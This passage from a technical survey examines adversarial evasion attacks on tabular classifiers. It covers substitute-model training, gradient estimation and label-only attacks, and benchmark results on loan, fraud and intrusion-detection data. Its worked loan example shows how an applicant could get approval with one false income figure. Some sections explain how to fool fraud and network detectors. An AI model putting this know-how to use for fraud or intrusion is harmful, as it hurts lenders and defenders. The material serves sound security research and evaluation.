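where c is the class that the target gave x, J_c is the substitute's Jacobian row for that class, and λ is the size of the step. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that a substitute needs the most examples in the directions where its output changes fastest. When they used random noise to choose the queries instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

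Suppose the substitute for the loan model already has the right signs. Setting λ = 0.1 gives the refused applicant less income and more debt, and the bank refuses again. With λ = −0.1, the result is the same row that FGSM produced at ε = 0.1. The bank approves it, so training on this row helps the substitute place the boundary between it and the original. Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign of λ every few rounds made a better copy. After nine rounds, the substitute agreed with a target network on 89.3% of test images, compared with 78.0% when λ was always positive. They suggest that inputs moved the same way every round end up at the edge of the permitted range.

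The set doubles every round, so 100 starting inputs require 800 queries after three rounds and 102,400 after ten. To save queries, the attacker can run the first σ rounds normally and then extend only κ randomly chosen inputs per round. With n starting inputs and ρ rounds, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the total as n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries.

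Papernot and colleagues tested the method on digit classifiers that three online services had trained for them without revealing the parameters. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.2% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 when the substitute started from 150 test images, and 78.7% when it started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a trackpad. With logistic regression as the substitute and only 800 queries, the rates were 96.2% for Amazon's model and 88.9% for Google's. This access was realistic for a public prediction service because customers can submit any input they like. Few banks would let one applicant request 800 quotes, although several people could divide the requests among themselves.

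*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out that only the substitute has to be differentiable, so the target can be a decision tree. A tree was the hardest target to copy, though. After nine rounds with λ always positive, a neural network substitute matched 62.8% of the tree's labels and 78–82% of the labels from four other kinds of target model. A logistic regression substitute matched only 38.4% of the tree's labels. But a poor copy can still be useful. In a test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60.1% accuracy produced examples that transferred at least about as well as those from substitutes with 71.4% accuracy.

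All of these experiments used images. With tabular data, the attacker has to turn each synthetic input into a possible row before submitting it. With λ = 0.1, a single step can't switch a one-hot category, so the substitute learns about a category only if the starting rows include it. A better method for tables would also swap categories when creating new rows.

### Which examples transfer best

JSMA normally stops as soon as the substitute predicts the target class, so the altered row is just past the substitute's boundary but may not be past the attacked model's. Papernot and colleagues therefore made JSMA continue until it had changed the maximum share of features allowed, Υ. Raising Υ from 7.14% to 28.57% increased the average transfer rate from 14.7% to 55.5%. Reducing the change to each pixel from 1 to 0.7 roughly halved the rate. When FGSM and JSMA were allowed the same total change,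 neither was consistently better.

The evidence on whether one-step or iterative attacks transfer better is mixed. Kurakin and colleagues found in "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" that one-step examples transferred better on photographs. A plausible reason is that repeated steps fit the example to details of one model that other models don't share. "Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" later showed that adding momentum makes iterative examples transfer better.

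In Grini and colleagues' tests on network records, by contrast, BIM did more damage than FGSM, but the gap almost disappeared once they removed the invalid rows. Someone attacking a tabular classifier therefore has little reason to prefer either attack in advance. If the substitute model is a logistic regression, both attacks produce the same row when BIM's steps add up to ε, so the choice doesn't matter.

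Transfer can also succeed where a direct attack fails. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it at ε = 0.3. FGSM fooled the network on 10.1% of images using the network's own gradient and on 38.5% using a substitute's. The training had made the network's gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the weakness. After training at ε = 0.3, the rates were 0.9% and 1.3%, so training at the larger ε defended against both attacks. According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers have used the substitute method to test their defences.

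### Transfer between tabular models

An attacker who gets no output from the target model can train a substitute on their own labelled data. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, count this among the most practical black-box attacks on intrusion detection systems, because outsiders can't see a detector's output. An attacker can also change the traffic at random without any feedback, but the results are inconsistent.

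Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek, in *Penetrating the Power Grid*, tested this kind of attack on records from a power-system testbed. The data have 128 features, of which 116 are electrical measurements and 12 come from control-room logs. The researchers gave half of the data to the defender, who trained a random forest, XGBoost and naive Bayes, a simple probability model. The attacker used the other half to train surrogates. The table gives the defender's accuracy on test data that combine altered malicious records with unaltered harmless ones:

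| Model | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | FGSM, ε = 0.45 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.7% | 78.4% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| XGBoost | 94.6% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 52.9% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

The harmless records make the attack's effect look smaller. If malicious records made up half of the test data, XGBoost's fall to 72.0% means the attack hid about 45% of them. But ε = 0.45 allows each value to move by almost half its range, and the study has no random-noise baseline to show how much of the fall came from the gradient.

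Mutua and colleagues also don't identify the model that supplied the gradient. The only surrogates they name are the same three kinds of model, and neither a random forest nor XGBoost has a useful gradient, so a differentiable model must have been involved somewhere. They don't give JSMA's settings either, so we can't tell from the table whether FGSM or JSMA transfers better.

The assumed attacker is an insider with administrator access who can record traffic and knows every feature the detector uses, but never queries the detector. Such a person could exist, but they would still have to label the recorded traffic. The procedure also alters values in the dataset, which is easier than making the grid's equipment produce those values.

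Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined how similar two models must be for an attack built on one to fool the other. They didn't test FGSM, BIM or JSMA, but two of their attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, also use gradients. On the UNSW-NB15 network traffic records, rows altered by untargeted DeepFool fooled the neural network they were built for 99.99% of the time. The same altered rows fooled a neural network with the same layers but a different training algorithm 99.8% of the time. Most of them failed on a deep belief network, which has a substantially different structure.

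The researchers then enforced rules about fixed features, permitted values and relations between columns. DeepFool's success rate on its own network fell almost to zero, leaving almost no examples to transfer. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 99.3% to 42.2%, and its constrained examples transferred to the similar network about as well as its unconstrained ones. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on how alike the models are than on whether the rows obey the rules, which would probably make it harder for an attacker who doesn't know what kind of model the target is. The test also lets the attacker set feature values directly, which an outsider usually can't do.

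A substitute can also go out of date. In experiments by elShehaby and Matrawy, regularly retraining a detector on new data reduced the effect of gradient-based attacks, even though the new data included no adversarial examples.

### Estimating derivatives from scores

If the quote form returns a probability, the attacker can measure derivatives without a substitute. The central difference for input i is

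(f(x with xᵢ + h) − f(x with xᵢ − h)) / 2h

where f is the returned score and h is a small change. For the loan applicant with h = 0.01, the attacker submits debt ratios of 0.61 and 0.59 and gets approval probabilities of 0.3015 and 0.3186. The estimate is about −0.86, the same as the exact derivative.

The derivative estimate is less reliable if the form rounds the probabilities it shows. Reported years in the job of 0.21 and 0.19 give approval probabilities of 31.2% and 30.8%. If the form shows whole percentages, both appear as 31%, so the estimated derivative is 0 and FGSM does not change that column. A larger step h would fix this.

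Each central difference takes two queries, so estimating one gradient over the 105 encoded inputs of the Adult data takes 210. FGSM needs one gradient, and ten BIM steps need ten, or 2,100 queries. JSMA also needs 210 queries per iteration, because each query returns the probabilities of every class. The seven iterations allowed at Υ = 14.5% would take 1,470. A one-sided difference compares each change with the original row, which reduces the number of queries per gradient to 106 but is usually less accurate.

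An attacker could not submit most of the 210 queries, because no form accepts a home-ownership entry of 0.99. It makes more sense to swap one whole category for another. The Adult data then requires 103 queries, 12 for its six numeric columns and one for each of the 91 possible swaps. Each query has a permitted value in every column. Whole-number columns also limit h. If the number of late payments has a range of ten, the smallest possible h is 0.1.

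ZOO, the best-known attack based on such estimates, searches for a misclassified row close to the original. It adjusts a few inputs at a time to reduce a combined score for closeness and misclassification, so it differs from FGSM in more than how it obtains derivatives.

On a decision tree, the difference estimate is usually zero when the step h is small, because both test rows reach the same leaf. If the tree's only split is at a debt ratio of 0.55, the attacker needs an h of at least 0.05 to get a nonzero estimate for an applicant at 0.60. With h = 0.1, the tree refuses at 0.70 and approves at 0.50, so the attacker can correctly infer that the ratio should be lowered. Alhussien and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran ZOO against a decision tree trained on traffic from smart devices. Raising h from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the attack's success rate from 0.045% to 27.84%. But a step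 that large can also skip a narrow region where the model would have given the wrong answer.

### When only decisions come back

When a model returns only a class label, a small change to a row usually leaves that label the same, so finite differences are zero for any model unless the row is close to the decision boundary. None of the three attacks can run directly on labels alone. The attacker can use the labels to train a substitute model or switch to an attack designed for label-only access.

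Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump both start from a row that already gets the desired answer. Suppose the applicant, whose income is 0.40 and debt ratio is 0.60, knows that the bank approves an otherwise identical person with an income of 0.70 and a debt ratio of 0.20. The applicant submits the midpoint, 0.55 and 0.40, and the bank approves. They then move halfway back towards their own values, to 0.475 and 0.50, and the bank refuses. Each query halves the remaining interval, and the search converges on 0.496 and 0.472, where z is 0.

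Labels are informative near the decision boundary because small changes to a row can flip them. If a slightly higher debt ratio leads to refusal and a slightly lower one to approval, the attacker learns the sign of the derivative with respect to debt ratio. HopSkipJump submits many small random changes around the boundary point, combines the answers to estimate the gradient's direction, takes a step and searches for the boundary again. Boundary Attack is simpler. It takes a random step that keeps about the same distance from the original row, then a small step towards that row, and keeps the result only if the model still gives the decision the attacker wants.

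Both methods suit continuous columns better than categories, since there is no midpoint between renting and owning a home.

### Fraud data and a live system

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) ran both attacks, as well as ZOO, against XGBoost on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applications, whose 20 columns become 61 inputs. They treated risky applications as fraud and attacked the 82 in the test data that the model had correctly flagged.

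At first, every attack failed. The software assumed that a row counted as safe once its risk score fell below 0.5, but the model flagged anything above 0.192. The attacks were therefore stopping too early. The researchers gave them the real threshold, then required valid values, and finally fixed four columns, including age and credit history:

| | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
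| Success with a threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success with the real threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of values that were impossible | 47.6% | 87.0% | 1.6% |
| Success with valid values and fixed columns | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The initial failure came from a fault in the test, since a real lender's yes or no would already reflect its threshold. The same mistake could affect an attack on a substitute. If the lender in the loan example refused anyone whose refusal probability was above 0.192, z would have to pass 1.44 instead of 0. FGSM would then need an ε of more than 0.22, compared with 0.08.

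Cartella and colleagues also adapted the attacks to avoid changing the ten columns that they assumed a human investigator would check. Across the successful Boundary Attack examples, this reduced changes to those columns from 592 to 214. In one ZOO example, changing only the applicant's checking account status lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, enough for approval.

The researchers then tested an unnamed fraud detection system in commercial use. They built adversarial transactions on a surrogate model and submitted 44 of them. The system gave 35 a lower risk score than the original transactions and automatically accepted six (13.6%). This is stronger evidence of a practical threat than the 100% success rates on the loan data, where the attacks could query the model freely. But the researchers assumed that the attacker had the training data, which would normally require a leak or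 an insider.

### Newer attacks on tabular models

Constraints did much more damage to decision-based attacks in a study by Silva and colleagues. They attacked CatBoost, another boosted-tree model, on 1,000 network records with two numeric and two categorical columns. The table gives the share of predictions that each untargeted attack changed:

| Attack | Without constraints | With constraints |
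|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| ZOO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adaptative Perturbation Patterns (A2PM) | – | 89.2% |

Without constraints, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into inputs that should hold 0 or 1. The constrained versions rounded the numbers and restored a single category, but only after the attack finished. Cartella and colleagues corrected each candidate row during the search, so their attacks could adjust to the corrections. This probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, although their data and models also differ.

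A2PM changes values according to patterns in the data and needs no gradient. It took 0.17 seconds to process all 1,000 records, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. Silva and colleagues built their tool for people testing their own models, who can query those models without limit. An outsider attacking an intrusion detector couldn't expect the same access.

ZOO's results also differed between the two studies. It always succeeded against XGBoost in one and never succeeded against CatBoost in the other. Neither study reports ZOO's finite-difference step, so the cause is uncertain. A step too small to cross any split would explain the result on CatBoost.

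In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) report higher success rates for an attack that they say needs only labels. It makes random valid changes until the decision flips, searches for the boundary, and then moves columns back towards their original values while the new decision holds. On five datasets and models including XGBoost, random forests and TabPFN, it reached the chosen class in 95–100% of attempts within ten iterations.

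The attack needs more than those ten iterations. It chooses which columns to change by using SHAP values, which estimate how much each column contributed to a prediction. Calculating these values requires either access to the model or many extra queries, and the researchers count neither. One iteration can also involve several queries.

Two of the datasets make the attack's success hard to interpret. One contains finished games of noughts and crosses, and the other gives the weights and distances on a balance scale. Changing a square or a weight can change the correct answer, so the model's new prediction may be correct. The credit data are a better test, and the attack succeeded against XGBoost in 95.8% of attempts on them.

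### What "black-box" leaves out

Many black-box experiments hide the model's parameters but still let the attacker see the exact list of inputs and change their scaled values directly. A real applicant or network intruder can change those inputs only indirectly, by filling in a form or sending traffic.

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, assess how likely an attacker is to have each kind of access. They think an expert could guess some of the features, because detectors tend to measure similar things, but would struggle to learn the complete list. The assumption that an attacker can change feature values directly is among the least realistic, since the attacker would have to control the software that calculates those values. elShehaby and Matrawy add that a change to the traffic affects the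 model only if it remains after both feature extraction and preprocessing.

Feedback is also hard to get. Alerts go to the network's administrators, and each query sends more suspicious traffic that another defence might notice. Apruzzese and colleagues see an exception where the detector automatically blocks traffic, because the attacker can check what gets through. Another exception is a commercial detector that the attacker can buy and test privately, though the target's copy may have different settings. Lenders and payment companies usually give more feedback, because they have to tell the customer whether the loan or payment went through.

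A hidden scaler is a smaller problem than a hidden feature. The attacker can scale their own data, run the attack on a substitute and convert the result back into dollars. Suppose incomes span $120,000 in the attacker's data and $200,000 in the bank's. With ε = 0.1, the attacker raises income by $12,000, which the bank's software converts to 0.06. If the other three columns match, the applicant's score rises by 0.88 instead of 1.00 and still reaches +0.08.

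Derived columns can make an attack on the feature list impossible to carry out. Suppose the form asks for income and yearly debt payments, and the bank divides the payments by the income to get the debt ratio. An applicant who earns $80,000 and pays $48,000 has a ratio of 0.60. They can't raise their income and keep that ratio without also reporting higher payments.

The link between income and debt ratio helps the attacker here. Reporting an income of $101,000 adds 0.315 to the score directly and another 0.499 by lowering the debt ratio to 0.475. The score reaches +0.01, and the bank approves the loan after one false answer. An attacker who estimates derivatives through the form would find this without knowing that the ratio exists, because the bank's responses reflect both effects. An attacker who trains a substitute model should therefore use the form's questions as inputs rather than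 a guess at the bank's features.

The table matches each kind of access to the attacks it allows. Query counts are for 105 inputs.

| What the attacker has | FGSM, BIM and JSMA | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and a useful gradient | All three run directly | None needed |
| Parameters of a tree model | Only on a smoothed version or a substitute | A search of the tree's splits or leaves |
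| Scores for chosen rows | All three, with estimated derivatives: 210 queries for FGSM, 2,100 for ten BIM steps and 210 per JSMA iteration; trees need a wide difference step | ZOO, Square Attack or a genetic search |
| Decisions for many chosen rows | Only on a substitute trained on the answers | Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump |
| Decisions for a few chosen rows | Only on a substitute, which may be a poor copy | A short search between a refused row and an approved one |
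| Similar labelled data but no answers | Only on a substitute, with no way to check the result before submitting it | Changes based on patterns in the data |
| No data and no answers | None | Guesswork based on knowledge of the field |

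## What the attacks achieve on real tables

An attacker with the parameters of a differentiable model can run any of the three attacks. Much of the evidence on how well FGSM and BIM work comes from *TabAttackBench* (He et al.), which tests both, along with PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, on 11 tables. Three of the tables mix numbers with categories: Adult (census records), COMPAS (criminal justice) and Electricity (energy). The other eight are entirely numeric.

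Four models were trained on each table: a logistic regression, an ordinary neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and two networks, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer, that use attention to process each column in the context of the others. Numeric columns ran from 0 to 1, and ε ranged from 0.01 to 1. The attacks were untargeted, and any altered row that the model misclassified counted as a success, whether or not the row could exist.

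### FGSM, BIM and PGD side by side

Each cell gives the success rates of FGSM, BIM and PGD, in that order, at ε = 0.3:

| Data (inputs) | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | TabTransformer | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (105) | 100 / 100 / 100% | 30 / 30 / 29% | 43 / 50 / 61% | 90 / 92 / 87% |
| COMPAS (58) | 100 / 100 / 100% | 84 / 84 / 93% | 98 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 99 / 77% |
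| Electricity (14) | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 99 / 99 / 90% |
| Higgs, physics (28) | 100 / 100 / 100% | 87 / 100 / 99% | 96 / 100 / 99% | 88 / 100 / 99% |
| house_16H, finance (16) | 100 / 100 / 99% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 85 / 74 / 82% |
| jm1, software (21) | 96 / 96 / 95% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 99% | 92 / 92 / 100% |
| Breast cancer (30) | 100 / 100 / 100% | 99 / 100 / 99% | 68 / 66 / 83% | 35 / 23 / 56% |
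| White wine (11) | 98 / 98 / 94% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 96% | 99 / 99 / 93% |
| Red wine (11) | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 79 / 80 / 81% | 93 / 93 / 93% |
| Phoneme, speech (5) | 66 / 66 / 54% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 63 / 86 / 85% | 56 / 81 / 80% |
| MiniBooNE, physics (50) | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% |

On the numeric tables, the three attacks' success rates are within one percentage point of each other in 17 of the 32 comparisons. In all 17, every attack succeeded on at least 92% of rows. Ties at such high rates mostly show that the attacks were allowed large changes. An ε of 0.3 lets each column move by 30% of its range, which is often far more than an attack needs. On Higgs, success had already levelled off at ε = 0.07.

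At ε = 0.3, FGSM's success rate on phoneme is more than 20 points below BIM's for both transformers. On Higgs, it is 13 points below BIM's for the ordinary network, probably because a single step of 0.3 overshoots. He and colleagues are therefore too generous to FGSM in places. They compared the attacks across the whole range of ε and describe the success curves as nearly identical on Higgs, house_16H, phoneme and MiniBooNE. In the preprint of the benchmark, they suggest that FGSM may be enough on Higgs and house_16H.

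The logistic regression results match the theory. FGSM and BIM have the same success rate on each of the 11 tables. PGD never does better than FGSM and does worse on five tables (by 12 points on phoneme), because ten steps of ε/10 can't always make up for its random start.

### Does BIM's step size explain the ties?

The benchmark paper gives two different step sizes for BIM. Its method section describes ten steps of ε/10, which add up to exactly ε, while its discussion section gives 0.2 as the default. If that means 0.2ε, the ten steps add up to 2ε, and BIM could move an input in the wrong direction twice and still reach the ε limit.

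Neither setting explains most of the ties. On logistic regression, BIM ends at the same row as FGSM with either setting. Where FGSM already fools a network on nearly every row, even a perfectly tuned BIM can barely improve on it.

Step size matters more on FT-Transformer. As ε rose, BIM's success rate on this model fell from about 35% to nearly 0 on the breast cancer data and from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE. When He and colleagues switched to 20 steps of 0.05, BIM kept a high success rate at large ε. These steps add up to half the distance of ten steps of 0.2, so BIM had been failing because it overshot, not because it couldn't move rows far enough. In the preprint, they also suggest that larger changes may carry rows across the boundary and back again, but the journal version omits this explanation.

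Network depth also affects how the attacks compare. Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, attacked intrusion detectors trained by reinforcement learning, which earned +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The networks had between one and eight hidden layers, and ε went up to 0.1. On the UNSW-NB15 traffic data, BIM became more effective than FGSM as the networks got deeper, especially from four layers upwards. It increased the rate of missed malicious records by up to 37% compared with FGSM. The ordinary network in *TabAttackBench* has only two hidden layers, so a near-tie there is weak evidence about deeper models.

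In the same experiments, the choice of training algorithm mattered more than the choice of attack. With FGSM at ε = 0.1, detectors trained with the A2C algorithm missed 27% of the malicious records in UNSW-NB15, while those trained with three of the other algorithms missed between 77% and 90%.

### Rows the model already got wrong

*TabAttackBench* counts an attack as successful on rows that the model had already misclassified. On the jm1 data, logistic regression has an accuracy of 80.75%. The Carlini-Wagner attack moved the rows by an average distance of zero, but its reported success rate is 19.25%, which is the model's original error rate.

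Counting the network's original errors as attack successes greatly inflates the weaker results. The ordinary network misclassified 16.6% of the Adult rows before any attack, and FGSM's reported success rate is 29.9%. If the original errors stayed errors, they account for more than half of FGSM's reported successes, and the attack caused new mistakes on 13.2% of all rows, or about 16% of those the network had classified correctly.

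A fairer success rate would count only rows the model classified correctly before the attack. It would also make models easier to compare, because their initial error rates in the benchmark range from about 3% to 36%.

### Why PGD seems to change categories

On the neural networks, FGSM and BIM left the category inputs almost untouched, while PGD changed about half. He and colleagues credit PGD's projection, but BIM uses the same one, so PGD's random start is a likelier cause. The benchmark's full results make it possible to test this. If no gradient reaches the category inputs, the noise should survive clipping in about half of them. If PGD also changes every numeric input, this predicts what share of all inputs should end up different:

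| Data | Numeric inputs | Category inputs | Predicted share changed | PGD on the three networks | Gaussian noise on the same networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6 | 99 | 52.9% | 51.8–53.0% | 52.1–52.3% |
| COMPAS | 8 | 50 | 56.9% | 54.6–56.7% | 53.9–54.3% |
| Electricity | 7 | 7 | 75.0% | 74.9–75.2% | 74.7–74.9% |

The prediction is close on all three tables, and Gaussian noise, which uses no gradient at all, changes almost the same share.

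PGD's distances fit as well. With ε = 0.3, half the category inputs should end up unchanged and the rest should move by a random amount between 0 and 0.3. The average squared change is then 0.015 per category input, which totals about 1.49 for the 99 in Adult. Adding 0.40 for the numeric inputs, as under FGSM, gives an L2 distance of √1.89, or 1.37. The measured distances on the three networks are between 1.33 and 1.36.

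PGD's results count against another explanation, that the gradient reaches the category inputs but always pushes them towards values that clipping cancels. FGSM and BIM would then leave those inputs unchanged too, but PGD's steps would remove the random noise, and far fewer than half of the inputs would end up different.

The random start is therefore the better explanation, although this is an inference that hasn't been checked against the benchmark's code. The least certain part is why the gradient is missing. A transformer that looks up an embedding for each category would break the gradient, but an ordinary network fed one-hot inputs normally wouldn't. Perhaps the benchmark's version of the ordinary network also uses a lookup.

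None of PGD's changes is large enough to select a new category, because ε is below 0.5. The noise may still have affected predictions, since PGD did 9 points better than BIM on the ordinary network for COMPAS and 23 points worse on FT-Transformer.

On Adult, FGSM fooled logistic regression on every row but the ordinary network on only 30%. He and colleagues conclude that transformers resist attacks better than simpler models on this kind of data. But FGSM could alter all 105 inputs of the logistic regression, even setting categories to impossible fractions. If the networks' category inputs have no gradient, it could alter only the six numeric inputs of each network, which may explain part of their apparent robustness.

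### How far the altered rows move

*TabAttackBench* also measures how noticeable each attack's changes are. He and colleagues rate FGSM, BIM and PGD as effective but easy to notice, and DeepFool as both effective and hard to notice. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat, steps to the nearest point on it and repeats until the class changes. For a linear model with score z and weights w, the step is

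−z · w / ‖w‖₂²

where ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. In the loan example that sum is 30, so DeepFool multiplies each weight by 0.8 / 30. It raises income by 0.08, lowers the debt ratio by 0.107, raises years in job by 0.027 and lowers late payments by 0.053. The L2 distance is 0.146, and any slightly larger step gets the loan.

FGSM needs an ε just above 0.08 for the same applicant, which gives an L2 distance of 0.16, slightly more than DeepFool's. With ε = 0.3, FGSM would move the row by 0.60 because it always uses the whole limit, even when about a quarter of it would be enough.

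Fixing FGSM's ε at 0.3 probably accounts for most of DeepFool's advantage in the benchmark. On logistic regression for the Higgs data, FGSM's average distance is 1.294 and DeepFool's is 0.014, a ratio of about 90. With the smallest successful ε for each row, FGSM would move at most √28 (about 5.3) times as far as DeepFool on a linear model with 28 inputs, ignoring clipping. The rest of the gap comes from the fixed ε. A fairer comparison would search for the smallest successful ε on each row, as some attack software does.

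FGSM, BIM and PGD changed roughly 80–100% of the numeric columns on most tables, as their design implies. BIM sometimes changed fewer than FGSM, probably because a column that moves five steps up and five steps down returns to its original value. On the white wine table with TabTransformer, for example, BIM changed 85% of the columns and FGSM changed 100%.

Even this measure depends on what counts as a change. In the full results, the Carlini-Wagner attack altered 99.8% of the ordinary network's inputs on Adult, although the average distance rounds to zero. Elsewhere in the paper, the attack's share of changed inputs on the mixed tables is mostly 0–2%, presumably because that figure ignores changes too small to matter.

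### Are the altered rows outliers?

To test whether altered rows look unusual, He and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a row is from the average row while allowing for how the columns vary together. For instance, a large loan might be ordinary in a row with a high income but might stand out in a row with a low one. They call a row an outlier if its distance exceeds a statistical cut-off.

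At ε = 0.3, at least 99% of the rows that FGSM, BIM and PGD produce on COMPAS are outliers. The paper describes Adult in the same way, but in its full results the outlier rate on the ordinary network is only 73% for FGSM and BIM and 39% for PGD. On the other three models, it is at least 94%.

Some of these rows would have been outliers anyway. The Carlini-Wagner attack barely changed the Adult rows, yet 16% of them still passed the outlier cut-off. On the numeric tables, Gaussian noise made at least 98% of rows outliers, so the measure barely distinguishes an attack from random noise. That comparison is less direct because the noise had a limit of 1, while the gradient attacks had a limit of 0.3.

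When an attack has a high outlier rate, a lender may be able to defend against it by flagging unusual applications for review. But a row can be statistically ordinary and still impossible, such as one with 2.4 late payments.

In their 2024 study of imperceptibility, He and colleagues proposed seven properties for judging altered rows. *TabAttackBench* keeps four of them: the distance moved, the number of columns changed, the distance from typical data and the size of changes to columns that vary little. It drops the three most directly related to whether a row is valid: leaving fixed columns alone, keeping values within a sensible range and respecting links between columns. The 2024 study's examples include an age that changes from 20 to 120 and an age that no longer matches its age group. The benchmark covers many more tables, but none of its measures would reliably detect either problem.

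The benchmark's opening example alters a German loan record by changing the term from 24 to 31.3 months, the amount from 2,384 to 4,606 marks and the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6. The paper calls these changes "minor yet realistic", but the loan amount almost doubles and a lender could easily check the age. The model's prediction also changes from no default to default, the opposite of what an applicant would want.

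### JSMA on network traffic

*TabAttackBench* doesn't include JSMA, so the best direct comparison comes from intrusion detection. After Rigaki (2017) and Wang (2018) ran adversarial experiments on NSL-KDD, *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* examined whether the altered records could occur in a real network and found that a large proportion were invalid. A 2022 follow-up article by Merzouk and three colleagues, reprinted in Merzouk's thesis, gives detailed figures for each attack.

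They trained a network with two hidden layers on each of three traffic datasets and altered only the malicious test records. The detection rate is the share of those records that the network still classifies as malicious:

| | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 | CIDDS-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate without an attack | 74.2% | 88.0% | 99.5% |
| Detection rate under FGSM | 25.8% | 12.0% | 0.5% |
| Detection rate under BIM | 25.8% | 12.0% | 0.5% |
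| Detection rate under JSMA | 25.8% | 12.0% | 0.5% |
| Average inputs changed, FGSM and BIM | 121 | 196 | 35 |
| Average inputs changed, JSMA | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Average largest change, FGSM and BIM | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average largest change, JSMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

On these networks, JSMA did as well as FGSM and BIM while changing about two inputs instead of all of them, so an attacker rarely needs to change more than a couple.

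Merzouk and colleagues knew of no clear explanation for the three-way tie. One possibility is that every attack reversed every prediction, so that records the network had detected escaped and records it had missed were caught. The detection rates before and after the attack would then add up to 100%, as they do on each dataset, allowing for rounding.

This could happen if the attacks used the network's own prediction as the label to move away from. FGSM would then take malicious records that the network already classified as harmless and push them towards the malicious class, whereas a real attacker would leave them unchanged. If this explanation is right, all three attacks succeeded on essentially every record that needed altering, and the 25.8% still detected on NSL-KDD results from how the test was set up.

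The tie between FGSM and BIM would then be another case of ε being set too high. DeepFool reduced detection almost as much, and its largest change to any feature averaged 0.05 on NSL-KDD and 0.01 on the other two datasets. The ε for FGSM and BIM was therefore between two and ten times as large as DeepFool's typical largest change. A smaller ε might have shown a difference between FGSM and BIM.

The attacks differ much more in how many impossible records they produce:

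| Problem | Attack | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 | CIDDS-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value outside its range | FGSM and BIM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | JSMA | 0.01% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Fraction in a yes/no input | FGSM and BIM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | JSMA | 31.9% | 68.3% | 0.7% |
| More than one category | FGSM and BIM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | JSMA | 31.0% | 68.3% | 0.7% |

Every record that FGSM and BIM produced failed all three checks. The researchers had switched off clipping to compare the attacks on equal terms, and without it the first check is much harder to pass. Clipping would bring values back into range but leave fractions in many yes/no inputs.

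Whether JSMA produces valid records depends on which two inputs it changes. On CIDDS-001 it nearly always chose inputs that could take the new value, while on UNSW-NB15 at least 68% of its records were impossible. Changing few columns reduces the risk of an invalid record but doesn't remove it. The checks also don't cover a fourth problem the article identifies, broken relations between columns, so the share of usable records may be even lower.

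### What these comparisons leave open

Many of the tables cover subjects that give an attacker little reason to fool a classifier, such as wine acidity or particle collisions. The network traffic datasets are more relevant but old. NSL-KDD goes back to traffic captured in 1998, while UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015 and CIDDS-001 from 2017, both from virtual networks. A detector trained on current traffic could have different weaknesses.

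*TabAttackBench* also counts errors in both directions, even though a loan applicant gains only when the model wrongly approves the loan. Merzouk and colleagues avoid part of this problem by altering only malicious records.

The choice of ε affects the rankings. To compare how noticeable the changes are, He and colleagues gave each attack the ε that most often worked best for it across all models and tables, which was 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD and 1 for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. A single value can't suit every table, since FGSM did best at 0.07 on Higgs and at 1 on some of the phoneme models.

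The models may not be typical either. He and colleagues trained all of them for 20 epochs with the same settings. On Adult, FT-Transformer reached 79.9% accuracy, below logistic regression's 83.4%, so it may have needed more tuning. A better-trained version might be easier or harder to fool.

Neither set of experiments includes a decision tree or boosted-tree model, although both are common for tabular data. Tests on a smoothed tree model or a substitute model would show how the rankings change.

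The most useful missing experiment would run FGSM, BIM and JSMA on the same tables, search for the smallest successful change to each row, and count a success only if the altered row is valid and the model had classified the original correctly. *TabularBench*, by Simonetto and colleagues, comes closest on validity, but it uses the same combined attack throughout, so its results can't be used to rank these three.
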